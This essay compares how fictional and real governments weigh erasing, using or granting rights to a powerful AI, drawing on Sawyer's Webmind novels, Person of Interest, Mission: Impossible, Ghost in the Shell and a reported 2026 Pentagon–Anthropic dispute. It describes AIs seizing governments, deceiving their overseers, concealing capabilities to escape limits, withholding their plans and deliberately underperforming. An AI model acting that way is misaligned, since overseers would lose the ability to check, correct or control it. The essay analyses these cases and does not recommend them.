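Sawyer gives the reader evidence about Webmind that Hume could never have had. *Posthuman in Waterloo* (2013), a review in *Canadian Literature*, points out that Webmind is the only first-person narrator in the trilogy. The chapter in which Hume explains why Webmind has to die opens with Webmind telling the reader that it likes Caitlin. Readers believe this because they generally trust a narrator who speaks only to them. An official who received the same words in a message from an unknown AI would have no such reason to trust them,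 since a hostile AI could write them just as easily.

Hume is therefore wrong about Webmind from the start, and most readers know it. Hugh Graham of the Calgary weekly *FFWD*, in a review listed under *Review Excerpts* on Sawyer's site, thinks the novel makes a compelling case that people should see emergent AI as a benefit and not a threat. But a novel can't make that case just by having its AI turn out well. Webmind's kindness is fictional evidence, an invented event treated as if it showed what would happen in reality. When Caitlin's mother cites *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as reasons to worry, Caitlin objects that they are only movies, and the same objection applies to the novel.

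Some readers found the outcome less settled, or harder to believe. Alex Hutchinson of *The Walrus*, quoted on AbeBooks, read *Wonder* (2011) eager to find out whether Webmind would be a blessing or a curse. The reviewer at Mike Finn's Fiction liked the trilogy but wasn't optimistic enough to accept Webmind's solution for mankind.

Sawyer gives Webmind a reason to be kind that doesn't depend on its good nature. Logos con carne explains that Webmind is more fragile than humanity, since it would die if the network's infrastructure collapsed, and that it has no creativity, so it needs people to keep its existence interesting. This answers Hume better than Webmind's charm does, because an AI that depends on people has a motive to keep them alive even as it becomes smarter. Its motive to keep them free is less clear, since the people Webmind needs to run power stations could do so under almost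 any government.

Webmind's takeover of China is awkward for Sawyer's side of the argument. Shelf Reflections complains that Webmind does "pretty much" what characters have warned about throughout the novel, which is to impose its own idea of what is best. Hume had feared a world in which no one could check such an AI. The end of *Wonder* proves him right, because a single mind has removed the government of a fifth of humanity and nobody could stop it. Sawyer presents this as a liberation, and perhaps it is one, but the people who run the world's governments have still lost control.

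### What Hume could have known

Sawyer chose the ending, so it is fairer to judge Hume by what he could have known that Saturday morning. His premises are that people can't outwit a smarter mind, that its kindness now is weak evidence of how it will behave later, and that there is little time to contain it.

Hume tells Moretti, "It's impossible by definition to outthink something that's smarter than you." This is true by definition only if "smarter" means better at everything that matters in a contest, and on its first evening with the family Webmind isn't. Malcolm Decter baffles it with one message in which he has scrambled the letters inside the words and another full of phonetic misspellings. Yet it instantly counts the twenty non-English words in the scrambled message, and it untangles questions about who knew what that a person couldn't follow without a diagram. People might be able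 to beat an AI with such uneven abilities for some time after it had surpassed them in most respects.

Hume could reasonably reply that Webmind's weaknesses won't last, but his premise that nobody can outthink it also counts against his plan, because it means nobody can rely on surprising Webmind with an attack. The premise supports erasure only while the AI is still weak enough to kill, so an official who believes it should become less willing to attack as time passes.

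Hume's claim about kindness is much harder to fault. When Moretti remarks that Webmind has done nothing but chat pleasantly with a girl, Hume answers that Moretti can't know this is all it is doing, and that even a benevolent AI might change. He is right about the first point, because Webmind has also read everything Caitlin ever posted in public and, on finding that a password protects her e-mail, has decided that it will have to do something about that. Its motive is affectionate, but neither Moretti's analysts nor Caitlin know what it intends.

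*Wonder* also supports the second point. According to Shelf Reflections, a part of Webmind detaches from the rest, loses its morals and emotions, and goads someone to suicide, apparently out of curiosity. So even Sawyer's benevolent AI can turn cruel if enough of it is missing. This gives Hume only limited support, because an attack that destroyed only part of Webmind might leave a similar remnant.

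The possibility of change doesn't show how likely it is. People and governments can also turn bad, and nobody concludes that it is safest to destroy them all while they are behaving well. Caitlin adds that the likelihood depends on how people treat Webmind. She thinks it is far more likely to become peaceful with her family as its mentors than with soldiers or spies trying to control it. Her only evidence is a few days' acquaintance with Webmind, but Hume has no evidence against her view, and he talks about the danger as if the government could affect it only by killing the AI.

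Events support Hume's view that the government has little time, because Webmind changes too quickly for weekly meetings to keep up. It learns to interpret pictures and understand Japanese overnight. The Decters and Masayuki Kuroda, the scientist who designed Caitlin's implant, are giving it new abilities while the officials wait for someone to answer the telephone.

But it may already be too late to erase Webmind. When Kuroda hesitates to help it see, Caitlin tells him that they have only vague guesses about what started it and no idea how to stop it, so they might as well make friends with it. She thinks it is growing so fast that it is already too late to kill it, while Hume agrees about the growth but thinks there is still a little time. Malcolm suspects that it may fail on its own, because most early software crashes and nobody designed Webmind to be stable. Any of the three could be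 right, but finding out would take time that Hume says nobody has, and this urgency also leaves his colleagues no chance to check the rest of his argument.

### When the numbers favor erasure

Hume's boldest claim is that "every way you crunch the numbers, it comes out safer to contain or eliminate" the threat than to leave it loose, but he doesn't give any numbers.

Sawyer sets out the intuition behind this claim in an earlier chapter, where Caitlin is reading about why people are bad at probability. On the African savanna, she reflects, people who mistook every movement in the grass for a lion usually survived. Even if they were wrong nine times out of ten, the mistakes did them little harm, while people who always assumed there was no lion were killed the first time they were wrong. Hume treats Webmind like the movement in the grass. But attacking a friendly AI might make it an enemy,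 a risk that doesn't arise when someone runs from harmless grass.

A simple calculation with illustrative figures, which come from neither Sawyer nor any study, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is hostile. Leaving a hostile AI running causes a loss of *L* = 1,000, and leaving a friendly one running brings a gain of *B* = 10. Destroying the AI counts as zero, because it avoids the loss and gives up the gain.

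Suppose first that erasure always works. Leaving the AI alone is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, and erasing it is worth 0. Erasure is better when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*) = 10/1,010, or about 1%.

On these figures, Hume is right. Officials should erase the AI even if they are 98% sure it is friendly, because the harm from a hostile AI would be a hundred times greater than the good from a friendly one.

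Now suppose that erasure works only half the time, and that a failed attempt turns a friendly AI hostile half the time. If the AI was hostile to begin with, the attempt halves the expected loss, from 1,000 to 500. If it was friendly, there is a 50% chance that the attempt destroys it, a 25% chance that it survives and stays friendly, and a 25% chance that it survives and becomes hostile. The attempt on a friendly AI is then worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −247.5 on average. The two choices are worth:

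- attacking: −500*p* − 247.5(1 − *p*)
- leaving it alone: −1,000*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

Attacking is better when 500*p* > 257.5(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 257.5/757.5, or about 34%. An official who thought there was a 20% chance that the AI was hostile would have to erase it in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

The same method gives a threshold for other assumptions:

| Chance that erasure works | Chance that a failed attempt turns a friendly AI hostile | Erasure is better if the chance of hostility exceeds |
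|---|---|---|
| 100% | Not applicable | 1% |
| 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 50% | 82% |

If a failed attempt to erase the AI changes nothing, even a method that works half the time is worth trying at Hume's 1% threshold, since the officials are no worse off when it fails. But failure can make an enemy of an AI that wasn't one, and this raises the threshold. Hume never mentions this possibility, although it should be the main thing he and the Secretary discuss.

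Pointing out how terrible a hostile AI would be doesn't solve his problem either. With perfect erasure, raising the loss tenfold to 10,000 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%. In the example where erasure works half the time, the same change lowers it only from 34.0% to 33.4%, because a larger disaster increases the harm of provoking a friendly AI almost as much as it increases the benefit of stopping a hostile one.

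The case for erasure also depends on how much good a friendly AI would do. Sawyer's Webmind cures cancer and eases international tensions, and a reader of *Wonder* might think *B* = 10 is far too low. If a friendly AI did half as much good as a hostile one did harm, officials would have to put the chance of hostility above a third to justify erasing it, even if erasure never failed.

Waiting could raise or lower the threshold in the table, though Hume assumes it can only make things worse. If Webmind spreads in the meantime and the chance of destroying it falls from 50% to 10%, the threshold rises from 34% to 82%, at which point Hume's own reasoning should turn him against an attack. But if Halleck uses the time to find out where Webmind is, the chance of success could rise to 90%, and the threshold would fall to 6%. The Secretary's order to do nothing rash is therefore sensible if the analysts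 are learning about Webmind faster than it is growing. On the day, they have no target, which suggests an immediate attack would have had a low chance of success.

This calculation leaves out the great harm of shutting down enough of the web to kill Webmind. It also counts Webmind's death as zero, and anyone who thinks Webmind has a right to live would object to that. No one in the novel could estimate *p* with any confidence either. But Hume claimed that erasure comes out ahead whatever one assumes, and this is false for ordinary assumptions. He would have had a good case if he had claimed only that erasure comes out ahead when the government has a reliable way to do it.

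### A standing limit

One way to make erasure reliable is to do it before an AI is capable enough to resist. The Turing police in Gibson's *Neuromancer* enforce a standing limit on how capable AIs may become, which makes the case for erasure a legal one.

This avoids several of the problems in Sawyer's control room. Nobody has to explain the policy to a supervisor who has never heard of it, or get a minister out of a meeting in Milan to approve it. A legislature can give dissenters a full hearing when no AI is growing during the debate. If the police act as soon as an AI reaches the limit, they also face it at its weakest, when they are most likely to succeed and a failed attempt is least likely to be catastrophic.

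A standing limit works best, though, on AIs that the authorities know about, because they can inspect the company that owns one and punish it for exceeding the limit. Webmind has no owner to inspect or punish, and it passed any plausible limit before any official knew it existed. The law would have helped Hume justify his decision, but it would not have helped officials find Webmind.

Publishing the limit also has a drawback. Because Pandora is secret, it can't deter anyone, but it also can't give Webmind a reason to hide before the first attack. An AI that knows the law knows what will happen if the police find out how capable it has become, so even one with harmless aims would have good reason to conceal its abilities or make sure the police could no longer enforce the limit.

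## The case for using it before a rival does

Officials who want to use the AI think it would be a serious mistake to study or erase it without considering other countries. If one country's scientists could build such a machine, another country's probably can too, and they will try harder once they hear that it is possible. A country that erases its machine will have none when its rival's is ready.

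The argument is about duty as well as power. People expect their government to defend them, and they can't defend themselves against a missile. If officials have a machine that could stop an attack but leave it idle because they distrust it, and the attack comes, they have kept to their principles, but people who were never asked whether they agreed with those principles have died for them. A private citizen who refuses to carry a gun, by contrast, mostly risks his own life.

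Someone can accept all this and still think the AI is as dangerous as Colonel Hume believes Webmind is. An AI that is dangerous when a friendly government controls it may be worse when an enemy does, and the state that gets it first can at least choose the safeguards.

The argument works only if a rival exists and is close behind, and if the advantage goes to the state rather than the AI. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because using an AI conflicts with containing it. A scientist can question a machine through one terminal in a locked room, but an AI that defends a country against missiles needs radar data, and one that looks for terrorists needs access to cameras and telephone calls. Officials who give an AI this access to get ahead of a rival accept a greater chance of losing control of it.

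### *A for Andromeda*

In the 1961 BBC serial *A for Andromeda*, the British government builds a computer from instructions in a radio signal without knowing who sent them or why. The scientist John Fleming helps with the work and then turns against it.

Once it is running, the computer supplies instructions for making living cells, and the biologist Madeleine Dawnay follows them. The computer electrocutes a laboratory assistant, Christine. Its next instructions produce an embryo that grows quickly into a woman who looks exactly like Christine (Julie Christie played both). The scientists call her Andromeda, and she can communicate with the computer directly.

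The government has good reasons to be pleased with Andromeda. Foreign missiles are passing over Britain in orbit, and the country cannot bring them down until she and the computer design an interceptor. Ministers then expect the computer to help industry just as much. Britain in 1961 could not match the superpowers' spending on weapons, so a machine that could design what its own engineers couldn't would have been very hard to refuse.

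Fleming objects that the unknown civilization that designed the computer and broadcast its design across space probably did so for a purpose unrelated to Britain's interests. The computer has since learned how human beings are made and produced one that obeys it. Fleming fears that Andromeda's purpose is to subjugate humanity. The interceptor doesn't prove him wrong, just as Webmind's kindness to Caitlin didn't prove that Webmind's intentions were good.

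Fleming can only infer the computer's danger from what it has done, and the ministers, who can see the missiles, take his lack of proof as permission to carry on. Each success makes the computer harder to stop. Once the country's defense depends on it, anyone who wants to switch it off has to explain what will replace it, and Fleming has no replacement. He destroys the machine with an axe, and Andromeda, now free of its influence, helps to burn the plans. She appears to drown as they escape.

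In Hoyle and Elliot's sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough* (1962), Fleming's axe attack turns out to have achieved much less than he thought. His colleague Dennis Bridger had been selling information to a fictional international company called Intel (the real chip maker was founded several years later). Intel has built a duplicate of the computer in Azaran, a small Middle Eastern country. Its representative kidnaps Fleming, Dawnay and Andromeda, who has survived, and takes them there.

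Anyone who had warned Fleming that the knowledge had already spread would therefore have been right, because he deprived Britain of its computer without ridding the world of it. But Intel learned about the design from a member of the British project, so Britain helped to create its rival by building the machine. The rival is also a company, so an interceptor would have been no use against it. The sequel supports the case for study more, because Fleming eventually discovers why the senders transmitted the message and how people can bring the computer under control.

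### *Person of Interest*

In the American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), created by Jonathan Nolan, the government already has a surveillance AI, called the Machine. Harold Finch built it to find terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It monitors cameras, telephone calls and e-mail across the country. Finch doesn't trust officials with this data, so he has sealed the Machine to give them only the identity number of a person connected with a coming attack, and they have to investigate for themselves. Nobody in the government can search its data or tell it whom to watch.

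Late in the third season, an anti-surveillance group called Vigilance exposes the program and the government shuts it down. Terrorists are still planning attacks, and officials have lost their best way to find them. John Greer, who runs the private company Decima Technologies, offers them another AI, Samaritan. Decima stole and finished it after a different programmer had abandoned the project. Greer needs only the government's surveillance feeds to make it work.

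Finch and his friends get one early chance to prevent this. The Machine sends them to Roger McCourt, a congressman whose help Decima needs, and they realise that it probably wants them to kill him. Like Hume, Finch faces a threat that could become unstoppable if he waits, but he refuses to murder a man because of a prediction. McCourt lives and Decima's plan goes ahead.

Senator Ross Garrison, who has to approve the deal, first agrees only to a 24-hour test in which Samaritan receives the feeds for New York. Greer spends the day hunting for Finch. The test limits the length of Samaritan's access but doesn't show Garrison how Samaritan uses it.

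Vigilance then kidnaps Garrison, Greer, Finch and the official known as Control, who ran the Machine's program for the government, and puts them on trial in front of a camera. A bombing follows. Garrison decides the country can't do without protection and hands over the feeds. He doesn't know that Decima created Vigilance to frighten the government into this decision.

Garrison and Control benefit from the deal because Samaritan identifies suspects for them and, since a private company runs it, Garrison can deny responsibility if the public finds out. In return, they give up any independent way of checking the information it gives them. The Machine also gave officials very little information, but Finch arranged this to protect the public from the government, while Decima keeps officials ignorant to protect Samaritan. When Samaritan comes online, Greer asks it for orders instead of giving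 it any, so the government's contractor isn't in charge of it either.

The public knows the least. People have heard that the government shut down its surveillance program, but a more powerful one is watching them. Secrecy eventually traps the officials too. In the fourth season, Control shoots a suspect who insists that he is innocent, and begins to wonder whether Samaritan is lying to her. She visits the site of a gunfight that it has apparently covered up and finds fresh paint on the wall. She can hardly take this to a judge or a newspaper, because she would have to explain her own part in the program. When she investigates further, Samaritan's agents take her prisoner, and Samaritan has a group of people killed because it considers them disruptive. In the last season, Finch destroys Samaritan with a computer virus that also threatens his own Machine.

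The writers made the emergency a fraud, which makes Garrison's decision look worse. If Vigilance had been an independent group with more bombs, he would be much harder to condemn for wanting Samaritan. He would still have been wrong to accept it without any way to check on it, and a real emergency would have made that mistake easier to commit.

### The Entity in *Mission: Impossible*

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), every state wants an AI called the Entity, which none of them has. The Entity was aboard a Russian submarine when it tricked the crew into firing a torpedo that came back and sank them. It has since spread through the world's intelligence, military and financial networks, where it can alter any digital record. American officials trust their computers so little that they have a room full of typists copying secrets onto paper. The Entity's original source code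 is still in the wreck, and a key in two halves gives access to it. Governments believe that whoever has the complete key can control the Entity.

Eugene Kittridge, the director of the CIA, makes the officials' case to Ethan Hunt, the agent he has sent to find half of the key. He expects the next world war to be fought with missiles over the last supplies of energy, clean water and breathable air, and he expects whoever controls the Entity to decide what everyone else believes, perhaps for centuries. He thinks Hunt is defending an ideal that has never existed, and he tells him to pick a side. His argument assumes only that somebody will own the Entity and that Americans should prefer the owner to be their own government, not that this government is good.

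Hunt wants to destroy the Entity because he doesn't trust anyone with that much power. This is a stronger reply to Kittridge than it would be to the ministers in *A for Andromeda*. As far as the characters know, there is only one Entity, so destroying it would deny it to every government at once and end the race. Britain couldn't do that by burning its plans, because Intel already had the design. If any competent laboratory could build another Entity, Hunt would have to destroy each new one, and Kittridge's argument would regain much of its strength.

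In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity takes over the nuclear powers' arsenals one by one. Advisers urge President Erika Sloane to attack the other nuclear powers before it captures the American arsenal too. The race for the Entity has led them to plan an attack that would kill millions of people in countries that have done nothing, because a machine may be about to use those countries' missiles. Sloane gives Hunt time and a warship to try his own plan. He recovers the source code from the submarine, and his team traps the Entity in a small storage device. Sloane takes the American missiles offline instead of launching them.

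The films heavily favor Hunt's position. The Entity is murderous from the first scene, so nobody has to consider giving up a machine that might have done some good. No official explains how a government would control an AI that sank the submarine carrying it. The director of national intelligence, Denlinger, tries to make a deal with Gabriel, a killer who works for the Entity, and Gabriel kills him. But Hunt has a friend who can write the program needed to defeat the Entity. Kittridge fears that a rival government will get the source code, but none does while Hunt is refusing to hand over the key. Nobody answers Kittridge's forecast of wars over water and air.

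At the end of the film, Hunt stands in London holding the trapped Entity, even though he had said that nobody could be trusted with it. He answers to no voter or court. The audience knows he won't misuse it because it has watched him for eight films. A Chinese or Russian official wouldn't have that assurance, and might reasonably suspect that the United States had won the race after all.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

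A real dispute in 2026 tested how far a government could go to get a private AI on its own terms. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude was not secret, so the case only partly matches the plot, but the government wanted to use it in ways that Anthropic refused to allow.

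Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not deny that there was a rival. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that using AI to defend democracies was of "existential importance", and that his company had been the first of the leading AI developers to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic prohibited both in its contracts and through safeguards in its models, while the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for any lawful purpose". *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes e-mails, later released by a court, between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. The e-mails confirm that they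 were fighting over these safeguards and not over access to the technology.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 February, a day before the deadline, Amodei said his company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request'*, officials had threatened to cut ties and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry to meet the needs of national defense. It is an open question whether the Act would allow a president to order safeguards removed from an AI model. Of the powers in the dispute, the Act comes closest to the seizure in the fictional plot.

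The government instead chose to exclude Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Justice Department later described the ban more narrowly, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

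A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The table shows what happened to the power he used under each law.

| Power | What the government did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Officials reportedly threatened to invoke it | No reported use |
| The president's authority over federal agencies | Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | The September appeals ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using them |
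| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defense procurement | Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk | A California judge ruled against the designation in August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on procurement by executive agencies | Hegseth made a second designation | An appeals court in Washington upheld it in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act is hard to reconcile with the designations, because the government would have had to treat Claude as something the country needed, while the designations treat it as too risky to buy. The military also kept using Anthropic's models for a time to support operations in the war with Iran, even after talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

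In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March. In August she ruled that it violated the First Amendment, because the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. She called the official record behind the government's actions "slim". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, disagreed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

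Judges in Washington gave that uncertainty much more weight. In April they refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) says they weighed the harm to one company against the military's need to secure AI technology during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

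The evidence had some weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its special government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she believed this law, like the one in the California case, requires malicious intent.

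According to Krumins and Ligon's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. The majority did not decide whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would be wise. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. Anthropic (2026) had earlier told the court that it received his written determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March.

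The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses Amodei had named.

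*Person of Interest* partly supports both sides. Garrison let a private company run an AI on which the country's security depended, and he couldn't tell whom it was working for. The Pentagon's concern about a supplier that can change its model is sensible, and Garrison should have shared it. But the series is also about a government that secretly watches its own citizens through an AI, which is one of the two uses Anthropic refused. A state that took full control of Samaritan would avoid Garrison's mistake, but it could still do everything to the public that Finch feared.

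The race doesn't show which uses of AI a country should permit. Amodei accepted that China and Russia were adversaries and still argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, since an unreliable weapon may give a country no advantage. Others think the pace of the competition leaves little room for such limits. Cameron Chell, whose company Draganfly makes military drones, told Military.com that it would be "absolutely irresponsible" not to push the limits of the technology. He also thinks safeguards generally slow progress (Dennis, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*). Chell sells such systems, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He says that enemies using AI will decide so quickly that a human can only supervise the AI's decisions, but also that a human will still press the final button. If enemies are as fast as he says, the military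 will be under pressure to remove that final human approval too.

Unlike Garrison and the British ministers, the Pentagon could also buy AI from someone else. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were planning to move all classified work off Claude by October. Dennis lists Google, OpenAI, SpaceX/xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the companies allowed to supply the classified networks.

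Some of these companies' agreements have similar limits. OpenAI says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google's deal, as the BBC described it, rules out both uses unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's insistence on interpreting and enforcing them. OpenAI's statement of principles is more accommodating on that point, describing a company's role as helping to inform such decisions, not making them alone.

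## The case that it has rights of its own

Whether officials want to study, use or erase a secret AI, they weigh the harm it might do to people against the good it might do for them, and seldom ask what their decision would mean for the AI. If it has a mind, studying it may amount to experimenting on a prisoner, using it may be forced labor, and erasing it may be killing. On this view, the state should negotiate with the AI, shelter it or let it go.

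These would require very different things of a government. It can shelter an AI while keeping it confined, and it can break off negotiations, but it probably can't undo a release. All of them also depend on the AI having a mind, which the characters who defend it find very hard to prove.

### An asylum claim in *Ghost in the Shell*

Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) is set in Japan in 2029, when many people have replaced parts of their bodies with machinery. They call a person's consciousness a ghost and the body a shell. Major Motoko Kusanagi of Section 9, a security police unit, has human brain cells in an otherwise artificial body. She is hunting the Puppet Master, a hacker who breaks into people's minds and makes them work for him. One victim, a garbage collector, thinks he is trying to win back a wife and daughter he never had. The police can't fully restore his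 lost memories.

Then a factory assembles a cyborg body that nobody ordered. It walks out, and a truck runs it over. Section 9 finds no human brain cells in its head but does find signs of a ghost. Before Kusanagi can examine it, Nakamura, head of the Foreign Ministry's Section 6, comes to take it away. He says his agency lured the hacker's mind into this body and killed the original one. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, the hacker interrupts through the cyborg body to say that there is no corpse, because it never had a body. It adds, "As a sentient lifeform, I hereby demand political asylum."

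According to the Ghost in the Shell Wiki, Nakamura calls this ridiculous and objects that the Puppet Master is only programmed for self-preservation. The Puppet Master answers that DNA could also be called a program designed to preserve itself. This is a good reply to Nakamura's assumption that nothing with a built-in urge to survive can be alive. But it doesn't show that the Puppet Master has a mind, because bacteria also have DNA and we don't generally think they have minds.

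The Puppet Master also argues that memory makes a person an individual, and that computers have produced a new system of memory and thought parallel to the human one. *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, a student post from Vanderbilt University, observes that this argument makes thought and memory most important to existence while clearly separating the machine from humans. The argument may also include too much, since a government archive holds far more memory than any person, and the Puppet Master presumably wouldn't call it alive.

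In the exchange quoted in Movie Mistakes' *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, Nakamura then says there is no proof that the Puppet Master is a living, thinking life form, and it asks whether he can prove his own existence. The question shows only that Nakamura is demanding proof nobody could give. People rarely have to prove this to one another. They are built alike, so each has some reason to think the others have minds, but the Puppet Master can't appeal to that likeness.

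Kusanagi has a similar worry about herself. She has never seen her own brain and sometimes suspects that she was never a real person. When her partner, Batou, points out that people treat her as human, she says that is the only thing that makes her feel human. If she is right, her own status depends partly on treatment that the officials are refusing the Puppet Master.

One official finally objects that even if the Puppet Master has a ghost, the country doesn't offer freedom to criminals. This is the strongest objection because it doesn't depend on what the machine is. The Puppet Master replies only that the country has no death sentence. According to IMDb's quotations, Daisuke Aramaki, the head of Section 9, asks whether it is an artificial intelligence, and it says it is not AI but a living, thinking entity. Then Section 6's hidden agents open fire and steal the body.

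Section 9 works out that Section 6 created the Puppet Master, under the name Project 2501, for covert political work and then lost control of it. It therefore committed at least some of its crimes for the ministry that now wants it back. A court would need to know which crimes it committed before it became self-aware and who ordered them, which gives Section 6 a strong reason to prevent a hearing.

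Asylum is an odd thing for the Puppet Master to request, though. Crawford (2017), in *The Diplomacy of Ghost in the Shell*, discusses the film's two human asylum cases. Daita, a programmer on Project 2501, tries to leave Japan under the protection of a foreign embassy. Crawford explains that countries don't let foreign embassies grant asylum to their citizens in this way, except for some Latin American states that have an agreement among themselves. Colonel Maless, a deposed foreign leader, can apply because he is already in Japan. If the Puppet Master came from America, as Nakamura claims, its case would resemble the colonel's. In fact it is asking Japan for protection from Japan's own Section 6, so a court order against Section 6 would suit it better, if any court would hear a program.

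The Puppet Master would have had little chance of asylum even with a human applicant's rights. A Foreign Ministry official sees a choice between sheltering Maless, a human applicant, and giving aid to the government that overthrew him, and would like an acceptable excuse to deport him. Aramaki is no more sympathetic to the Puppet Master. He says he would have handed it over after taking a deposition, so he thinks it is enough of a person to be a witness without deserving protection. He orders Kusanagi to destroy it if she can't get it back.

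Kusanagi finds the AI and connects her mind to it. It tells her that it is incomplete because it can't reproduce or die as living things do, and it asks to merge with her. She wants a guarantee that she will still be herself, and it admits there is none. Section 6's snipers destroy its body, but Batou saves Kusanagi's brain, and the merged mind wakes in a child's body. The government calls the affair a terrorist incident, the Foreign Minister resigns, and nobody rules on the AI's asylum claim.

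The Puppet Master tells Kusanagi several things it left out of its speech to the officials. It had known about her for a long time and tried to stay at Section 9 because of her, and it expects her to bear their "varied offspring into the net" after they merge. It could still deserve asylum despite holding this back, but if Aramaki had been persuaded, he would have sheltered an AI without knowing that it planned to fill the network with its descendants.

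### The boy in *D.A.R.Y.L.*

The machine in Simon Wincer's film *D.A.R.Y.L.* (1985) is much easier to like. A secret American military project to develop a super-soldier produces Daryl, a boy with a cloned body and a computer brain, according to Encyclopedia.com's *D.A.R.Y.L.* One of the scientists dies helping him escape. Daryl, who has lost his memory, goes to live with foster parents, Joyce and Andy Richardson. Then two of his makers, Jeffrey Stewart and Ellen Lamb, pose as his parents and take him back.

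Joyce had found it hard to get close to a boy who needed nothing from her. On a friend's advice, Daryl deliberately played badly at baseball so she could comfort him. When the scientists ask about the game, he says he did it to relate to others. Stewart is amazed, but Lamb calls Daryl "it" and says it is merely learning to copy behavior. The game fits either view, because a lonely child might fail on purpose to win affection, and so might a machine that had worked out what adults like.

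Lamb changes her mind and tells General Graycliffe that "a machine becomes human when you can't tell the difference anymore," as quoted in Movie Mistakes' *D.A.R.Y.L*. Her rule avoids Nakamura's impossible demand for proof, but it makes Daryl's status depend on who is looking and how closely. A surgeon, for example, could tell the difference at once. A machine could also qualify by becoming a better mimic, whether or not it felt anything.

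The military considers the project a failure because Daryl has emotions, which are the best evidence that he has a mind, and it orders his destruction. The scientists argue that shutting him down would be equivalent to murder, as TV Tropes puts it. A military that wants a weapon is in a bad position to judge whether the weapon is a person, because a yes would mean giving the weapon up.

Stewart refuses to let it happen and escapes with Daryl, but is fatally shot at a roadblock. Daryl steals a military jet and ejects before it blows up, but drowns in a lake. Lamb restarts Daryl's electronic brain, and Daryl goes home to the Richardsons because the military thinks he is dead. The military has never accepted that he had a right to live, so he is safe only while his survival stays secret.

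### Consent in *The Artifice Girl*

Franklin Ritch's film *The Artifice Girl* (2022) only partly fits the plot, because its agents belong to a non-governmental organization. Two of them, Deena and Amos, question a programmer named Gareth about images of a young girl called Cherry. He reveals that Cherry is a program he built to catch child abusers online, and that it has become far more advanced than he intended. The agents recruit Gareth and Cherry to their team.

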